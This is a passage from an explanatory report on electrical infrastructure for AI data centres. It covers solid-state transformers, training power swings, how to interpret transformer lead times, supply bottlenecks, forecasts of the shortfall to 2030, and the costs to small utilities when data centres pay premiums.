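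The reported fault is unrelated to power. If Kyber is delayed, suppliers of 800 V equipment will have another year to finish and certify their products, and most Nvidia racks installed in 2027 will still run at 54 V. Total demand for power may barely change, because SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to compensate by selling many more racks of the current type.

### What solid-state transformers could replace

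A conventional transformer is large partly because the grid's frequency is low. For a given voltage and number of turns, the cross-sectional area of steel the core needs is inversely proportional to the frequency. At 20,000 hertz instead of 60, the core could in principle have about 1/330 of the area, although heat and insulation requirements offset much of that saving.

A solid-state transformer takes advantage of this in three steps. Transistors turn the grid's alternating current into direct current and then switch it on and off thousands of times a second. A small transformer changes the voltage of this rapidly alternating current. A second set of electronics turns it into steady 800 VDC. The device also regulates its output and can replace both the distribution transformer and the equipment that converts AC to DC.

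High voltage makes solid-state transformers difficult to build. On a 34.5 kV line, the voltage between a wire and ground peaks at about 28 kV, while even the newest silicon-carbide transistors block only 10 to 15 kV. Designers therefore have to connect many modules in series, divide the voltage evenly among them, and insulate each one. Huntington and Tu report that most products on sale take inputs of about 15 kV, while many of the largest AI sites distribute power at 34.5 kV. Lee and colleagues write that reliability has to improve before solid-state transformers can fully replace conventional ones.

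The first DC power blocks may therefore contain ordinary transformers with rectifiers, which would do little to reduce demand for transformers. If solid-state versions succeed, the example site could power its racks with 35 blocks of 4.8 MW, plus about nine spares. These blocks would replace roughly 78 of the site's 94 distribution transformers. The rest would remain because the cooling equipment would probably stay on AC.

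Nvidia's power blocks wouldn't replace the three substation transformers, which have the most troublesome lead times. Each block converts what Nvidia calls "grid power" to 800 VDC in a single step, but that input is medium-voltage power that the substation has already stepped down. On a 230 kV transmission line, the peak voltage to ground is about 188 kV, nearly seven times that of a 34.5 kV line. A single substation transformer also handles 120 MVA, while the largest block in Nvidia's plans handles about 10 MW.

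### Power swings during training

Because the GPUs in a large training run work in sync, their power use falls together whenever they wait for one another's results. Meta's 2024 paper "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that such pauses could instantly change a data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts.

These swings change the local voltage, which can make lights flicker and can wear out the mechanical switches that transformers use to adjust their output. The forces on a transformer's windings also grow with the square of the current, although a swing of a few seconds is too short to heat its oil much. Resonance is a greater danger. Turbine shafts can twist back and forth 10 to 40 times a second, and distant parts of a grid can exchange power in cycles of one to ten seconds. A training job whose steps repeat at a matching rate can amplify these oscillations. Song and colleagues cite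 real events in which interactions between electronic converters and loads caused oscillations across a facility or a grid.

Capacitors can smooth the fastest changes in power draw. Each power supply in Nvidia's new power rack is rated at 18.3 kW and stores 1,200 joules. If its load spent equal time at 100% and 40% of that rating, its capacitors would have to supply or absorb about 5.5 kW to keep the draw from the grid steady, which they could do for about 0.2 seconds. Phases of two seconds each would need about nine times as much storage.

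Batteries can cover longer swings. Nvidia's optional battery shelf provides 80 kW for 60 seconds, more than 600 times the energy stored in a shelf's six power supplies. But a job with a five-second step would charge and discharge the battery 17,000 times a day, so it makes sense to use capacitors for the quick swings.

Software can also smooth the load. An operator can raise the power limit gradually when a job starts and run pointless calculations when the GPUs would otherwise wait. The second method wastes electricity. Suppose a job runs at full power 70% of the time and at 40% for the rest. Filling the dips to 90% would raise its energy use by 18%. For the GB300, Nvidia combined capacitors with both kinds of software control and reported in 2025 that, in its own test, peak demand on the grid fell by up to 30%.

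Some grid operators limit how fast a large load can change. According to Song and colleagues, the limit is 10 MW a minute in Alberta and 60 MW a minute in Denmark. If a job across the whole example site crashed and the racks' power fell by 100 MW, the site would have to reduce its draw from the grid over ten minutes in Alberta. A battery could make this possible by absorbing about 8 MWh, or about 1.4 MWh under the Danish limit.

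A battery of that size is a modest purchase for a 200 MW site, but the developer has to plan for it early because the utility tests a new site before connecting it fully. A failed test could delay a data centre even after its transformers have arrived.

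## How to read a transformer lead time

A factory can build a power transformer in a few months, but an American buyer who orders one today will probably wait two to three years for it. For most of that time the factory is filling earlier orders and hasn't started on the buyer's transformer, so a quoted lead time mainly measures the factory's queue.

### From specification to substation

The buyer starts by specifying the capacity, the voltages, the permitted losses and the space available. These requirements vary so much that manufacturers build only about 1.3 units of each design, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014). *Innovation for the transformer supply chain* (Pereira, 2026) still uses that figure. The example site would be easier to supply than most because one design would work for all three of its 120 MVA units.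 The engineers choose how much steel and copper to use. More metal usually reduces losses but makes the unit heavier and more expensive, and the unit must be small enough to transport.

To make the core, workers cut grain-oriented electrical steel into thin sheets and stack them. An insulating coating on each sheet stops wasteful currents from circulating through the core, according to AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer* (2025). Other workers wind the coils from paper-wrapped copper. A high-voltage coil is usually a stack of flat discs joined by one continuous conductor. To keep the conductor continuous, workers wind some of the discs from the inside out and then turn them over by hand, according to Virginia Transformer's *Transforming Energy for America*. Workers then lower the finished coils onto the legs of the core, close the core at the top and connect the leads.

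The assembly then has to dry, because water weakens the insulation. The paper and pressboard arrive with about 5% moisture, and drying them to less than 0.5% can mean removing many litres of water, according to Transformers Magazine's *Vapor phase transformer drying*. In the vapour-phase method, hot solvent vapour heats the assembly inside a sealed chamber and a vacuum draws the water out. The steel tank must be ready before drying ends, or the insulation will start reabsorbing moisture from the air. Workers retighten the bolts, lower the assembly into the tank and fill it with oil under vacuum. The oil insulates the coils and carries their heat to the radiators.

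Next, technicians check the voltage ratio and the losses, and test the insulation at voltages well above normal. For transport, a crew drains the oil and removes the radiators and the bushings, the insulated conductors that carry current through the tank wall. The Department of Energy lists a 75 MVA unit at 110 tons and a 300 MVA unit at 170 tons, so each of the example site's transformers would probably weigh between 110 and 170 tons. Railways normally carry up to about 100 tons. Heavier units need special railcars, of which North America had about 30 in 2014, or road transporters that require permits from every state on the route.

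Taishan Transformer, a manufacturer, publishes times for the main stages. The other figures in the table are rough engineering values.

| Stage | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | 1–2 weeks | Taishan Transformer |
| Core and coils | 2–4 weeks | Taishan Transformer |
| Drying | 2–7 days | Engineering value |
| Assembly and tanking | 1–2 weeks | Taishan Transformer |
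| Oil filling and testing | 1 week | Taishan Transformer |
| Transport | Days by land, 4–8 weeks by sea | Engineering value |

The longest of these times add up to only 18 weeks, about a seventh of a 128-week wait. Taishan Transformer's figures come from sales material and look short for the largest units, but *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (Vir, 2024) reports a similar typical production cycle of 20 to 80 days at another manufacturer, Prolec GE Waukesha.

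An order takes longer than building the transformer, because the buyer has to approve the drawings and the factory has to obtain materials. The Department of Energy reports that in 2010, when queues were much shorter, American factories delivered large transformers in 5 to 12 months on average. If an order still takes that long without a queue, the queue accounts for 76 to 106 weeks of a 128-week wait, or roughly 60% to 80%.

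Slow component deliveries could keep transformer lead times long even if the order queue disappeared. In 2014, high-voltage bushings took up to five months to arrive. By September 2026 they took two years, according to *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026). A factory that orders bushings as soon as it receives an order with a 128-week lead time can still finish on time. But it couldn't cut the wait to one year unless it kept bushings in stock or its suppliers delivered faster.

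### How a queue sets the lead time

When a factory is full, a new order has to wait until the factory has delivered everything ahead of it:

lead time = orders waiting ÷ yearly deliveries

A transformer's lead time is the number of units on order divided by the number the plant delivers each year. This is a form of Little's law, a standard result in the study of queues. A plant that delivers 50 transformers a year and has 123 on order needs 2.46 years to deliver them, so it quotes 128 weeks. With 202 on order, it quotes 210 weeks. If each transformer spends 80 days in production, the same law implies that the plant is working on only about 11 of the 123 at any time.

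If the plant receives 60 orders a year and still delivers 50, its backlog grows by 10 units and its lead time by about 10 weeks each year. The average American lead time rose from 50 weeks in 2021 to 128 weeks in mid-2025. The plant's lead time would have risen as much if it had received about 69 orders a year.

If orders then fell back to 50 a year, the lead time would stay at 128 weeks. The lead time falls only when the plant delivers more transformers than are newly ordered, or when the plant expands. A long lead time therefore shows that orders exceeded deliveries at some point. A reader has to look at how the lead time is changing to judge whether they still do.

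The formula treats all transformers as equal, although a very large one can occupy the winding machines and test hall for much longer than a small one. It also assumes that the factory is full and serves its customers in order. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports that factories for large units use about 70% of their capacity on average worldwide, so some plants must have spare capacity while others have queues of several years.

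### Duplicate and speculative orders

An order book can include transformers whose orders will be cancelled, because a buyer who fears a long wait may order from two manufacturers and cancel with the slower one. Suppose 25 of the 123 orders at the example plant are duplicates. The plant still quotes 128 weeks, but if those buyers cancel in time, a new customer will wait only about 102 weeks.

Earlier ordering can also lengthen the queue, even when buyers intend to take every transformer they order. Suppose a plant receives orders for 50 transformers a year and delivers 50, and all its customers decide to order six months earlier than they used to. The plant receives a one-time surge of 25 extra orders, which adds 26 weeks to its lead time. The customers still need the same number of transformers and receive them no sooner, but the longer quoted lead time gives them a reason to order even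 earlier.

There is good evidence that buyers are ordering earlier. Boucher and colleagues found that long waits were forcing utilities and developers to secure factory slots further ahead, which led to delays and cancellations. In May 2026, pv magazine reported that some firms were paying a premium for slots before choosing a site. These orders may still turn into real projects. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes how Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to supply Microsoft with their power.

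The evidence for duplicate orders is much weaker. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* mentions analysts who suspect that double-ordering has inflated the backlog, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

The best-documented case of over-ordering involves small pole-mounted transformers. Schwartz reports in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* that many utilities stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023. Orders then fell and lead times eased. Large units are less likely to follow this pattern, because a utility can use a spare pole-mounted transformer in many places, while a custom 120 MVA unit costs millions of dollars and fits few sites.

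Some sellers deny that there is a shortage. Patrick Tarver, who brokers transformers, says in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* that he can deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He blames utilities' lists of approved suppliers, which exclude factories that could deliver sooner. Tarver has an obvious interest in saying this, and the magazine could not easily check his claim. But some factories have idle capacity, so it is plausible that a flexible buyer can get a transformer sooner than average. Few buyers try because approving a new manufacturer involves audits and factory inspections and can take several years, according to the Department of Energy. Skipping approval is risky when a failed transformer could leave the site short of power.

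### Survey results and their dates

The table gives Wood Mackenzie's survey results for the United States.

| Survey period | Power transformers (weeks) | Generator step-up transformers (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 120–130 | 120–130 |
| 2024 | 120 or about 150 | 120 or about 150 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 138 | 148 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 | 143 |

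Many articles give the last figure as 144 weeks, although Wood Mackenzie reports 143.4.

The firm's analysts published two averages for 2024. Chopra and Boucher gave 120 weeks for transformers in general, while Schwartz gave about 150 weeks for power and step-up units over two quarters. Waits in the following year were longer than the first average but shorter than the second. Schwartz's figure matches the later survey categories more closely, so waits for power and step-up units had probably begun to fall by mid-2025.

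The change within 2025 is also hard to interpret. The average wait for a power transformer fell by 10 weeks in a single quarter. If the example plant kept its output steady and nobody cancelled, a drop that large would mean it received only two or three orders that quarter instead of the usual 12 or 13. It is more likely that factories raised their production plans, buyers cancelled orders, or the survey covered a different mix of transformers. An 8% rise in expected output would be enough to shorten the wait by 10 weeks.

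Articles published in 2026 often present these numbers as current. In June, 赵's *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高* reported that lead times had reached a record high, but it cited the survey from the second quarter of 2025, which had recorded a fall. The Next Web put the average at about 128 weeks "now", and Global Data Center Hub did the same in August, but Foley & Lardner gave the survey's date. As of December 2026, the survey is about a year and a half old.

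Newer evidence suggests that waits have levelled off. Rystad Energy's 2026 *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts lead times at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest class, above 100 MVA, which includes the example site's transformers. According to Power Peak Digest, Rystad Energy also found that lead times largely stopped growing over the past year, with typical waits of two to three years in Europe and North America. An estimate of about 128 weeks is therefore still reasonable for the example site, even though it comes from an old survey.

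Some waits are longer. In January 2026 the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, put waits at up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). Power Peak Digest mentions three to six years for some large units.

The four-year figure from the consultancy PwC is also the upper end of a range. Its analysts said that waits for high-capacity units had reached "as long as four years". Reuters Events published this, pv magazine repeated it in May 2026, and Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*, took it from pv magazine in October. Dunlop kept "as long as" but then called the figure a hard constraint on modernising the grid. None of the three accounts gives the number of orders the figure is based on, so it can't replace a survey average.

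### Distribution transformers and switchgear

Distribution transformers have shorter lead times than power transformers. Large buildings usually use a pad-mounted distribution transformer, which sits in a locked steel cabinet on a concrete base. Large sites use three-phase units, while single-phase units mainly serve homes. Wood Mackenzie's 2025 figures are averages for new orders.

| Equipment | First quarter of 2025 (weeks) | Second quarter of 2025 (weeks) |
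|---|---|---|
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformer | 30 | 46 |
| Single-phase pad-mounted transformer | 20 | 24 |
| Switchgear | 47 | 44 |

The increase from 30 to 46 weeks is the most worrying change for developers, because the example site needs 94 distribution transformers of roughly this type. But if a developer ordered all the transformers at the same time, the distribution transformers would still arrive more than a year before the power transformers.

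Older figures for distribution transformers are much higher. Schwartz put pad-mounted units at about 75 weeks in 2024, and Fayyaz says waits for distribution transformers peaked at more than 100 weeks in 2023 before easing. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*, published in April 2026, still gives two years, roughly double the current wait, but that figure comes from a February 2024 report.

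Switchgear lead times vary widely between suppliers. The Next Web reports that some suppliers have effectively sold their production through 2028. For a new customer in mid-2026, that would have meant a wait of about 130 weeks, three times the 2025 average. Both figures can be right, because an average can include suppliers with open slots, and the market may have tightened since the survey. Switchgear for transmission voltages is also a different product from the medium-voltage switchgear inside a site. A developer therefore can't assume the switchgear will arrive before the transformers.

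### How long the wait was before the pandemic

Any claim about how much waits have grown depends on the starting point, and published accounts of the normal wait differ by a factor of about ten. The table converts months to weeks. Its normal wait for Power Peak Digest is half the current two to three years, because the article describes the current wait as about twice the 2019 level.

| Account | Period | Wait (weeks) |
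|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, American factories | 2010 | 22–52 |
| Department of Energy, foreign factories | 2010 | 26–69 |
| Wood Mackenzie, in POWER Magazine | Before the pandemic | 30–60 |
| Fayyaz, first figure | Before the pandemic | 30–61 |
| Fayyaz, second figure | Before the pandemic | 52–61 |
| Power Peak Digest | 2019 | 52–78 |
| 赵 | Before the pandemic | 12–16 |
| The Next Web | "Before the boom" | 104–130 |

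Most of these accounts give a lead time of between seven months and a little over a year. Wood Mackenzie told POWER Magazine in 2024 that the wait depended on the transformer's size and on whether the factory had built the same design before. In the same article, Fayyaz gives two ranges for large power transformers, both consistent with the other estimates.

赵 gives a lead time of 12 to 16 weeks, which is hardly enough to design and build a large custom unit, so the figure probably applies to smaller transformers. The same is probably true of AVEVA's "a few weeks". The Next Web's 24 to 30 months probably applies to the market just before the surge in AI construction, when waits had already risen.

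A wait of 128 weeks is about two to four times as long as an earlier lead time of 30 to 60 weeks, but would be an eight- to elevenfold rise if the earlier lead time were 12 to 16 weeks. Very long waits also existed before the current shortage. In 2014 the Department of Energy wrote that lead times could reach 18 to 24 months when demand was high, and five years in extreme cases where a manufacturer couldn't get a key part or had to do a lot of new engineering.

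### Questions to ask about a quoted figure

The first thing to check about a lead time is the class of transformer it covers. Wood Mackenzie groups its averages by type, not voltage, so its 128-week average can include both a modest substation unit and one for a 345 kV line. Rystad Energy's minimum wait for the largest units is twice its minimum for most others. A useful quote for the example site would specify a 120 MVA transformer that steps 230 kV down to 34.5 kV.

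A reader should next check whether the number is an average or a maximum. "Up to", "as long as" and "can take" indicate a maximum. In November 2026, for example, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported that an order can take more than three years. The average could still be two and a half years. A developer should budget for the average and estimate what the maximum wait would cost.

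Lead times also vary by region. For large units, Fayyaz gives 48 to 60 months in Europe, up to 60 in North America and about 12 in the Asia-Pacific region. The European range is much longer than Rystad Energy's two to three years, perhaps because Fayyaz describes larger or more specialised transformers. The Asia-Pacific figure is shorter than either European estimate, but demand in China and India limits how much of that region's capacity foreign buyers can use. An American buyer needs to know which factory will build the unit, because the buyer's own country may have little effect on the wait.

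Two customers of the same factory can also face very different waits. Schwartz describes buyers who commit to a number of transformers years ahead, specify only the main characteristics, and confirm the details 16 weeks before production starts. If production then takes 80 days, the factory can finish the unit about 27 weeks after the buyer confirms the details. A new customer at the same plant might wait 128 weeks. Large cloud companies and utilities can make such commitments more easily than a developer with one site, so an average lead time is probably too long for them and too short for a newcomer.

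Lead times also depend on which events mark their start and end. Wood Mackenzie counts from receipt of the order, while Tarver's 12 to 14 months start only when the buyer has approved the drawings. If drawing and approval take three months, Tarver's offer becomes 15 to 17 months on Wood Mackenzie's basis. Both periods end at delivery. A crew then has to refit the bushings and radiators, fill the tank with oil and test the transformer, which typically takes two to six weeks. With a 128-week lead time, energisation (when the site first receives power for use) therefore comes 130 to 134 weeks after the order at the earliest.

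## How to judge whether transformer supply will catch up

The United States will probably still be short of large transformers in 2030, though the gap should be smaller than it is now. Most forecasters expect demand to exceed supply for the rest of the decade, but they disagree about the size of the gap because they make different assumptions about data centres and measure supply differently.

### Where the demand comes from

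American electricity use fell by 1% between 2010 and 2020 and has since risen by 7%, according to *Transformer troubles*, a Wood Mackenzie analysis by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske. Demand for transformers has grown much faster. The table shows Wood Mackenzie's estimates, as reported in *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (Cuthrell, 2025).

| Class | Growth in US demand, 2019–2025 |
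|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformer | 274% |
| Power transformer | 116% |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformer | 77% |
| Single-phase pad-mounted transformer | 39% |
| Pole-mounted transformer | 30% |

Step-up transformers lead the table because new power plants need them, and wind and solar projects account for much of that demand. Congress cut support for clean energy in 2025, so demand from these projects could weaken.

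Replacement demand is harder to predict. The Department of Energy found in 2024 that 55% of distribution transformers in service were more than 33 years old. Thomas and colleagues describe these as well beyond their expected life, but *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) uses a lifetime curve in which about 86% of transformers still work after 33 years and half after about 46. Utilities can therefore postpone many replacements when prices are high, at the risk of more failures. Those orders will come later, possibly just as new factories open.

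Data centres are the most uncertain part of demand. In April 2026 Wood Mackenzie forecast that the US market for data-centre transformers, switchgear and other electrical equipment would grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030, according to Marshall (2026), in *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*. The American Public Power Association reports that the same forecast has data-centre capacity rising from about 24 GW in 2026 to 110 GW in 2030, an increase that would account for 68% of all growth in electricity load.

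The forecast's equipment numbers roughly fit its capacity numbers. Wood Mackenzie expects the number of pad-mounted transformers for the largest cloud companies to rise from 1,573 in 2025 to 9,395 in 2030. If those are yearly purchases of 3 MVA units, the 2030 figure would supply 100 sites like the example, or 20 GW, which is close to the 21.5 GW or so of new data centres a year that the capacity forecast implies. However, the numbers for switchgear and panel boards also rise almost exactly sixfold, so Wood Mackenzie has probably multiplied new capacity by a standard list of equipment. In that case, any error in the capacity forecast would change every equipment number by the same proportion.

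Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) gives a much lower starting point of $2.6 billion in 2025. To reach $65 billion from there, spending would have to grow 25-fold while the number of units grew sixfold, so a starting point of $20 billion is easier to believe. Bloomberg also puts total US spending in 2030 at $215 billion, which would make data centres' share 30%. The 40% share in many reports is the upper end and assumes accelerated demand.

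Whether transformer supply catches up depends largely on how many planned sites developers finish. According to the American Public Power Association, projects totalling 183 GW have signed construction or electricity supply agreements, and another 600 GW or so are still looking for power. In Wood Mackenzie's slower scenario, equipment shortages and grid queues persist and capacity reaches about 95 GW by 2030. Wood Mackenzie also warns in *The US data centre electrical equipment market* that some projects will never start construction.

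A data centre also creates demand for transformers elsewhere on the grid. Yao and Dvorkin assume that each gigawatt of new generation needs 1.1 GVA (1,100 MVA) of step-up transformers and 2.25 GVA of transmission transformers. If a utility built 200 MW of generation for the example site, it would need about 670 MVA of these transformers, slightly more than the 640 MVA at the site. Adding the two figures may count some transformers twice, because the site's substation is part of the connection to the transmission grid.

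### What holds back supply

Transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals are aligned so that it magnetises easily in one direction. Cleveland-Cliffs' Butler Works in Pennsylvania is the only American mill that makes it. WPXI's *Butler steel mill gets millions of dollars to boost production of material* (2026) reports that the company is spending $200 million there and the Department of Energy $75 million. The money will pay for an induction heater, among other things, and should raise output by 25% when the project finishes in 2028. Recycling can't easily add to the supply, because melting old cores destroys the crystals' alignment.

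American factories can import electrical steel or finished cores, so the mill's output doesn't strictly cap their production. Monthly core imports rose from $10 million in 2018 to more than $40 million in 2025, according to Cuthrell. But Alimento (2026), in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, still counts electrical steel among the chief bottlenecks and argues that the grid needs a more modern grade. If so, 25% more of the steel the mill makes now would help less than one might expect.

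Manufacturers also blame a shortage of skilled workers for their failure to raise output. Winding copper coils is slow, specialised work, and a company can't hire experienced winders in large numbers if its rivals need them too.

The US imports about 80% of its power transformers and half of its distribution transformers, which limits how much new American factories can help. Suppose the country wants 100 power transformers and gets 70, with 56 from foreign factories and 14 from American ones. If imports stayed the same, American factories would have to make 44, more than three times as many, to close the gap.

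Mexico is the largest foreign supplier, with 34% of American transformer imports by value in the year to July 2026, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). About 95% of Mexico's transformer exports already go to the United States, so American buyers can't get many more by outbidding other countries and would need Mexican factories to expand. The council also warns that factories in friendly countries may depend on Chinese materials, which China could restrict.

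Tariffs raise the cost of both imported transformers and American ones. In August 2025 the United States charged 50% tariffs on copper and on goods from India and Brazil, while Mexican and Canadian transformers that met the terms of the regional trade agreement were exempt. The copper tariff adds little to the cost of a transformer. At Yao and Dvorkin's average of 66 tons of copper per GVA, a 120 MVA transformer contains about 8 tons. If copper costs $12,000 a ton, a 50% tariff adds about $48,000 to a transformer that costs millions. A 50% tariff on the finished transformer adds far more.

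Manufacturers could afford to expand faster. Power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019, and Schwartz found that makers' margins on them had quadrupled. But a new factory takes years to pay for itself, and executives remember earlier slumps. Cleveland-Cliffs' chief executive told S&P Global (2021) that Butler Works' previous owner, AK Steel, had been ready to close the mill before Cleveland-Cliffs bought it. American factories would be especially vulnerable in another slump because their transformers cost an estimated 10% to 25% more than imports, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*.

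### What the new factories will make

Transformer manufacturers announced about $1.8 billion of expansion for the North American market between 2023 and mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits*. Only part of that money will help a developer who needs a large substation transformer.

- Siemens Energy is spending $150 million on a transformer factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, and expects to start production in early 2027.
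- Eaton is spending $340 million on a South Carolina factory for three-phase transformers, due by 2027. Eaton mainly makes distribution transformers, so the plant should help with the units beside the data halls.
- Hitachi Energy has announced $1 billion for transformers and other grid equipment in the United States, including a new factory in Virginia. It is also expanding a Virginia plant for dry-type transformers, which use no oil and mostly serve buildings, and building a Pennsylvania plant for high-voltage switchgear and breakers.

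Hitachi Energy has committed $9 billion worldwide, and S&P Global reports that the company's chief executive doesn't think demand has peaked. Some of the added foreign output will reach American buyers as imports, so counting only American factories understates the growth in supply.

A new factory also won't relieve the shortage as soon as it opens. RMI says new plants can take several years to reach full production, and utilities still have to approve them as suppliers. A plant that opens in 2027 may do little to shorten the queue before 2029. Extra shifts and production lines at existing plants can help sooner. But most recent investment is in final assembly, so the new plants will compete with the old ones for steel and copper parts.

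### Wood Mackenzie's forecast to 2030

In 2025 Wood Mackenzie expected the shortfall in power transformers to shrink from 30% of demand to 5% by 2030, and the shortfall in step-up transformers from 47% to 14%. It expected a surplus of pole-mounted transformers but a growing shortage of three-phase pad-mounted units, as developers built more data centres, vehicle chargers and factories.

Not all of the demand left unmet by a 30% shortfall joins the factories' queue. If demand at the plant that delivers 50 transformers a year were 71 and every buyer placed an order, the lead time would grow by about 22 weeks a year. But in the surveys, the average wait for a power transformer fell in 2025, so some buyers must have postponed projects, kept old equipment or given up. They could return when waits improve, which would slow the recovery.

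Waits could still be long in 2030 even if the shortfall that year is small. Suppose the same plant starts 2026 with 123 transformers on order and raises its output evenly from 50 that year to 75 in 2030. If it receives 60 orders a year, it will still have about 110 on order at the end of 2030 and quote a lead time of 77 weeks. With 70 orders a year, it will quote 111 weeks. In both cases the plant would deliver more transformers than it sold in 2030, but it would still have a long backlog.

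This explains how Wood Mackenzie could forecast a 5% shortfall while its analyst Ben Boucher expected supply constraints to last "well into the 2030s". The 5% figure is probably too optimistic now, because it predates the firm's April 2026 report on data centres, whose slower scenario assumes equipment lead times will stay at 18 to 36 months.

### How the Johns Hopkins model works

Manufacturers seldom publish their production capacity, so Yao and Dvorkin use a five-step method to estimate how much equipment the available metal could make. Their study covers transformers and other equipment that connects power to the grid or its users, such as solar inverters, backup power supplies and car chargers.

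1. They project growth in power plants, data centres and electric vehicles to 2030, and convert it into equipment. Each gigawatt of generation needs 5.67 GVA of transformers, once distribution transformers are included.
2. They add replacements for old equipment, using a lifetime curve for each type.
3. They convert the equipment into metal. An ordinary transformer takes 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per GVA.
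4. They estimate the metal supply from a global database of trade between industries. The database has no category for this equipment, so they assign it 4.6% of the materials used for electrical machinery.
5. A computer model divides the metal among the types of equipment each year. It first makes as many balanced sets as possible, and then gives priority to grid transformers, followed by equipment for power plants and finally equipment for users such as data centres.

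For each metal in each year, the model has to satisfy one condition:

sum of (metal per GVA × GVA built) ≤ metal available

In the modest scenario, electricity demand grows by 1.8% a year, and developers finish every data centre under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. In the high scenario, demand grows by 2.8% a year, and developers finish every project in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning. The trade-disruption scenario adds a 70% cut in materials from countries outside a group of American allies, trade partners and neutral states. In the last scenario, sensors let existing transformers carry more load safely, which cuts the need for new ones by 10%.

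| Scenario for 2030 | Transformer shortfall | Shortfall in all equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Modest growth | None | 16.0% |
| High growth | 14.5% | 28.5% |
| High growth with trade disruption | 25.0% | 36.2% |
| High growth with better use of existing transformers | 5.0% | 22.3% |

These figures come from the preprint of a study that *Cell Reports Sustainability* published in November 2026. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports nearly the same numbers but applies the 16%, 30% and 36% shortfalls to equipment other than transformers. Those percentages match the preprint's totals for all equipment, including transformers. In the high-growth scenario, the preprint's figures imply a 78% shortfall in equipment other than transformers.

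Tuddenham also reports that data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall. In the preprint's high-growth scenario, data-centre equipment and car chargers together account for only 42 GVA of the country's 270 GVA shortfall, or about 15%. The two-thirds figure presumably also includes the power plants and grid equipment needed to serve data centres.

### How far to trust the model

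The model's shortage begins in 2027 because demand jumps. Even with modest growth, the equipment needed nearly doubles from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, and it reaches 754 GVA in 2030. Supply grows much more slowly, and steel consumption for this equipment rises only 16% between 2024 and 2030. The model holds the equipment's share of materials at 4.6%, although in a real shortage manufacturers would bid metal away from other industries. With high growth, the shortfall in all equipment is 36.7% if the share is 4.15%, its lowest value from 2012 to 2021, and 21.4% if the share is 4.99%, its highest value in that period.

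The model's least convincing result is that copper runs out before any other metal. At 66 tons per GVA, the 632 GVA of transformers built in the model in 2030 would need about 42,000 tons of copper. The preprint puts copper consumption for all this equipment at only 9,200 tons that year, and the two figures seem inconsistent. Even 42,000 tons is under 3% of the refined copper that the United States uses each year, so a modest price rise should attract enough.

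Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It treats steel as one material, about 79% of it American, so it misses the dependence on a single mill for grain-oriented steel. It also leaves out factory space, skilled labour and specialised parts. Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge that real deliveries could be lower for these reasons, and present the results as scenarios rather than forecasts.

The study shows no transformer shortage under modest growth, partly because its model allocates metal to grid transformers before solar inverters or data-centre equipment. The study is more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on growth. Going from modest to high growth raises total demand by about a quarter but more than doubles the shortfall.

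### Why the forecasts differ

Wood Mackenzie compares yearly supply and demand for each class of transformer, while Yao and Dvorkin combine transformers of every size and limit production by the metal available. Yao and Dvorkin's 14.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Wood Mackenzie's 5% for power transformers. In *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Gordon (2026) expects the shortage to persist through 2030 despite new factories, but gives no single percentage in the main forecast. RMI also expects shortages until at least 2030.

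A shortfall of 5% to 15% in 2030 is a reasonable planning range for large transformers if data centres keep growing quickly and trade stays open. The shortage could end sooner if AI companies cancel many projects. Surveys of orders and deliveries would show such a change earlier than lead times, which reflect old backlogs. Falling prices for production slots would be another early sign.

### Who loses when data centres pay more

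AI companies can pay high prices for transformers because delays are expensive. At Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt, the land, buildings and utility works for the example site cost about $2 billion. If that money costs 8% a year, each idle week costs about $3 million, before counting the chips. Suppose each of the site's three substation transformers costs $5 million. A 20% premium on all three would add $3 million, so it would pay for itself if the transformers arrived a week earlier.

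Boucher says some manufacturers have demanded 20% more from customers with year-old orders to keep the delivery date, and that the largest cloud companies are willing to pay. A small utility has less money and may need a regulator's approval to recover the cost from its customers. Dvorkin told Tuddenham that transformers would go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium", the reverse of the order in the Johns Hopkins model.

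Small utilities and their customers are therefore the most likely losers. Bills rise if a utility pays the premium, but if it waits, it must run old transformers longer and may have no replacement when one fails. RMI reports that equipment shortages are also delaying power plants and new housing. Builders of small wind and solar farms are at a similar disadvantage because they need step-up transformers but earn much less per megawatt than an AI company. Large utilities that reserved factory slots years ago are safer.

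One benefit of high prices is that they give manufacturers a reason to expand. If data centres paid for new factories through long contracts, other buyers would eventually gain from the extra capacity. If they just outbid a utility for an existing production slot, they get their transformers sooner and the utility gets its transformers later.

### Which policies would help

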